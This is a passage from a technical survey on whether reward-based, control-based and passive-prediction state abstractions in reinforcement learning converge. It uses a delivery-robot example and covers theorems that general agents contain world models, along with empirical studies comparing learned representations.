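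Adding many more goals may also leave the abstraction unchanged. In an Ex-BMDP where every reward has the form $R(s,a)$, grouping latent states by their endogenous state $s$ satisfies the conditions for all the rewards at once. The coarsest abstraction for this family of rewards is at least as coarse as this grouping, so it never separates states that differ only in their clouds. If the family includes a reward for being in each endogenous state, the abstraction is exactly the endogenous state. The abstraction depends on which features the goals involve, and the number of goals matters only if new ones involve new features.

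*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) makes a similar point in causal terms. Bisimulation keeps only the variables that affect reward, directly or through other variables (its causal ancestors). A robot that has learned to open door A may therefore leave door B out of its abstraction.

For the delivery robot, each row below adds to the goals of the row above:

| Rewards | Position | Lamp | Traffic light | Clouds |
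|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | drops | drops | drops | drops |
| Reaching any of several addresses | keeps | drops | drops | drops |
| Signalling with the lamp | keeps | keeps | drops | drops |
| Not crossing on red | keeps | keeps | keeps | drops |
| One reward for each possible next image | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |

When the robot has to signal as well as deliver, its reward abstraction matches the control abstraction. Adding the penalty for crossing on red makes the reward abstraction finer than the control abstraction, and adding further goals cannot reverse this. More varied goals therefore don't always make the two abstractions converge.

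Even in the last row, passive prediction may not agree with the other abstractions. On the ring where a flag reverses the buttons, it can still leave out the flag, because giving the agent more goals doesn't change the video it learns from.

All this assumes that the encoder doesn't receive the agent's goal as input. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead compares state-goal pairs. A robot one street north of its customer may then be in an equivalent situation wherever the customer lives, provided the surroundings are alike. An encoder that receives the goal can serve many addresses without keeping every distinction that any of them requires.

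### Why agents with many goals need a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give another argument for convergence. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that an agent capable of pursuing many multi-step goals must have learned how its actions change the world, even if nobody trained it to make predictions.

They assume that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the transition probabilities never change. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal can also specify actions. Goals can be combined into sequences or offered as alternatives. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's policy takes the goal as an input and never randomises. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the policy's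 chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch its first action can work out the transition probabilities. Suppose the robot gets up a certain kerb with probability 0.7 each time it tries. An experimenter gives it a choice between two goals:

- sound the horn, then get up the kerb in at most $k$ of the next ten attempts
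- flash the lamp, then get up the kerb in more than $k$ of the next ten attempts.

An optimal robot picks whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. The chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. The robot therefore flashes the lamp when $k$ is 6 or less and sounds the horn when $k$ is 7 or more. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only where the two goals are about equally achievable or where $\delta$ is large. Richens and colleagues show that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

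$$\big|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(s'\mid s,a)\big(1-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even if the agent achieves only 10% of the best rate, the bound at depth 10,001 is 0.022. The proof uses only $n$ of the possible goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal.

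Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is nearly 0.005 for the agent that achieves 90%, almost five times the probability. That agent could have learned nothing about the transition and still meet the condition.

The result also fails for short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their first action. They need to know which action is most likely to work, and the best choice is the same whether two actions' chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal short-sighted agent places no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

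In a test of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem is good evidence that general competence requires knowledge of the world's dynamics. But those dynamics are $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which includes the action, so the theorem supports action-conditioned prediction more than passive prediction. Because it concerns what an observer can recover from the agent's choices, it doesn't show that the agent plans with a model or that its encoder arranges information in any particular way.

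### Goals that mention only some features

In the theorem, goals can mention any part of the state. The experimenter could tell the robot to sound the horn if it expects at most $k$ clear skies during its next ten waits at the depot, and to flash its lamp otherwise. The robot can't influence the clouds, but it must predict them to choose well. An agent competent at all such goals must therefore know the dynamics of uncontrollable features too, so an abstraction that keeps only what the agent controls would be too coarse.

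If the goals mention only position and lamp, the agent doesn't need to model anything else. The clouds in an Ex-BMDP can't help the robot reach a position or set its lamp. If two worlds differ only in how the clouds move, the same policy is therefore optimal for every such goal in both, and one can't infer the clouds' movement from it. The theorem still applies to the smaller process made up of position and lamp, so the agent must model that process. The same two limits thus apply to bisimulation and to what a capable agent has to know.

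Richens and colleagues assume full observation, which a robot with a camera rarely has. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to randomise, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Otherwise, the agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. With $\delta=0.2$, it must favour the more achievable goal once that goal's best possible chance of success exceeds 62.5%. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n/n$.

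The extension to partial observation is limited because the goals still refer to the true state. A robot whose camera always shows the same picture could achieve such a goal by moving at random after its first action, without knowing it had succeeded. This counts as optimal because the theorem sets no time limit. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, an optimal agent needn't know the underlying world, and which transitions an observer can recover is an open question. That question applies to systems that receive their goals as pictures, such as V-JEPA 2-AC.

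### New environments

Agents may also have to cope with changes in the environment itself. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt had already proved that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a red light and stopped cars always appear together in the same frame. To plan for any goal in this world, the robot needs to know how likely the combination is, but not which one causes the other. But if a police officer stops the cars, the robot needs to know that this won't turn the light red. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

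### Similarity between trained world models

These theorems concern perfect abstractions or knowledge that an observer could recover from behaviour. They do not address whether trained networks come to represent the world alike. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li and colleagues trained world models for five simulated tasks, including mazes, pushing a block and handling a rope. The models used different frozen image encoders, but all were trained to predict their encoder's next output from past outputs and actions.

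They measured the similarity between the predictors' internal states by how much their nearest neighbours overlapped. They compared each model with the one that planned best overall, which was built on the smallest version of DINOv2. Over ten rounds of training, models built on the encoders SigLIP and MAE became more similar to it on most tasks. The model built on ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed far from the others, which were all built on transformers. Its architecture may not be the only reason for this difference, because it was also by far the worst planner on block pushing and on one of the navigation tasks.

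Similarity between the encoders doesn't fully explain the convergence. Li and colleagues found that after one round of training, the predictors were usually less similar to each other than the encoders' outputs were. By the tenth round, the predictors had often become more similar to each other, but they generally weren't becoming more like their own encoders. With longer training, their similarity sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so they didn't steadily approach a common representation.

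Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. With the first layers from the DINOv2 predictor and the last from the SigLIP predictor, the combined model solved 90% of trials in an open maze and 62% in a harder task with a wall. When the first layers came from the MAE predictor, combined models solved over 70% in the maze but at most 2% in the wall task. The MAE predictor on its own was weaker in the wall task, and an adapter can't supply information that the first layers lack.

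The results support convergence among action-conditioned predictors that share an objective and an environment. They can't show whether encoders trained for reward, control and passive prediction would converge, because the encoders were frozen and the objective was always the same.

### Alignment with movement

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better robot models organise visual input according to how the robot has to move. Its alignment score also measures the overlap between nearest neighbours. For a given recorded episode, it counts how many of the ten episodes closest in hand movement are also among the ten closest in the model's representation of an image and the instruction.

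Across 12 models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, the correlation between this score and success in simulation was 0.72 (1 is a perfect linear relationship). Among five policies tested on real robots, it was 0.83. For eight vision-language models that had not yet trained on robot data, the score had a correlation of 0.68 with the later performance of robot models built from them. Scores on question-answering tests had a correlation of only −0.15 with later performance. Some representations are therefore better suited to action than others before any training on actions, which supports the passive view.

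Training on actions still made a difference. When Xie and colleagues froze the vision encoder while the rest of a model learned from robot data, alignment was 41% lower and success 40% lower than when the encoder could adapt. But this comparison involves only two models, and the other correlations rest on 5 to 12 models. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that increasing alignment makes robots succeed more often. A high alignment score also doesn't mean that the encoder has discarded any information, since it can group scenes by movement and still encode the clouds.

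### Convergent structure in transducers

A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces observations. Its behaviour is the probability of each sequence of observations given each sequence of actions. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether machines with nearly the same behaviour must have a similar internal structure.

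More varied goals do not make the abstractions converge for unrestricted transducers. Cifuentes constructs a simple behaviour for which no single machine is a good simplification of all the machines that produce it.

The answer is yes for minimal linear transducers, in which the state is a vector and each action-observation pair multiplies it by a matrix. Let one behaviour have a finite minimal machine, and let a second behaviour differ from it by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a linear map translates the second behaviour's minimal machine into the first's with an error of at most $2\Gamma\varepsilon$. The constant $\Gamma$ is large when different states give nearly the same predictions. If $\Gamma=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the error is at most 0.04.

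In a predictive transducer, the hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what past actions and observations reveal. Rare events can prevent these transducers from converging. Two models of a street might make the same predictions except after an unusual siren. Their overall behaviour would be almost identical, but one model would have a state with no close counterpart in the other. Cifuentes proves that predictive transducers converge if their predictions are close after every possible history, however unlikely.

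The positive results suggest why models like those of Li and colleagues might develop similar structure. But these results apply only to models that predict the same effects for every sequence of actions. A passive predictor doesn't model those effects, and an encoder that discards information about the clouds doesn't predict the same observations. The results therefore don't imply that either will share the structure of a full action-conditioned model.

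### Comparisons on the same images

None of these studies of convergence compares encoders that learned to act with encoders that learned passively from the same data. In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a model that recognises actions in video with a separately trained robot policy. After learning one linear map for each model, they matched the two models' representations of an action more than 60% of the time. Matching worked better for tasks the models performed successfully. However, they paired examples by written instruction, so the models may share little more than information about which task is under way.

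*The Right Future for Action* (2026) compared three frozen encoders on the same robot observations. Future changes in the representation were easiest to predict for VGGT, which was trained on geometry. A linear readout explained 40% of the variation in these changes, compared with 15% for V-JEPA 2 and 13% for DINOv2. But VGGT's representation was the least informative about the robot's next actions, and V-JEPA 2's was the most informative. Being easy to predict is therefore a poor guide to being useful for action, although the encoders differ in more than their training objective.

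*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs emerge from supervised, unsupervised, and reinforcement learning* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) is the closest study to a matched comparison. It used eight networks with the same architecture, trained on the same family of first-person images. One network learned to guide actions in a reinforcement-learning task, four learned to predict task-related labels, and three learned without supervision. Their representations diverged, but there was only one reinforcement-learning task, so the study can't show whether more goals would narrow the gap.

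Even agents that learn the same task can represent it differently. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents to find a goal in a branching maze, using the same images and nearly identical networks. DQN, which learns action values, gave similar representations to places that play equivalent roles in the maze, even where the correct turns differ. PPO, which adjusts its policy directly, gave similar representations to places with the same best action. A third agent, which learned values but collected data as PPO does, resembled DQN, so the difference probably came from the learning objective. Training on more goals might reduce the difference, because fewer pairs of places would share the best action for every goal, but Halvagal and colleagues didn't test this.

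Changing the goals can also have little effect on the representations agents learn. *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2020) compared agents that searched the same environments for different sets of objects. Their visual representations differed no more than those of agents that had the same targets but different random starting points. An encoder trained on one set of objects also helped new agents learn to find the other set. The two tasks required much the same knowledge of rooms and obstacles, so an abstraction for one would contain most of what the other needs.

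A direct test would vary only the goals, keeping the images and the network fixed. One series of agents would learn 1, 10 and 100 goals that involve only what they can move, while a second would also learn goals that depend on traffic lights or the weather. Another encoder would learn from the same recordings with the actions removed. If learned encoders follow the theory, those in the first series should stop changing once the goals cover everything the agent can move, and should still ignore the clouds. Those in the second should increasingly resemble an action-conditioned predictor as the goals depend on more of the scene.
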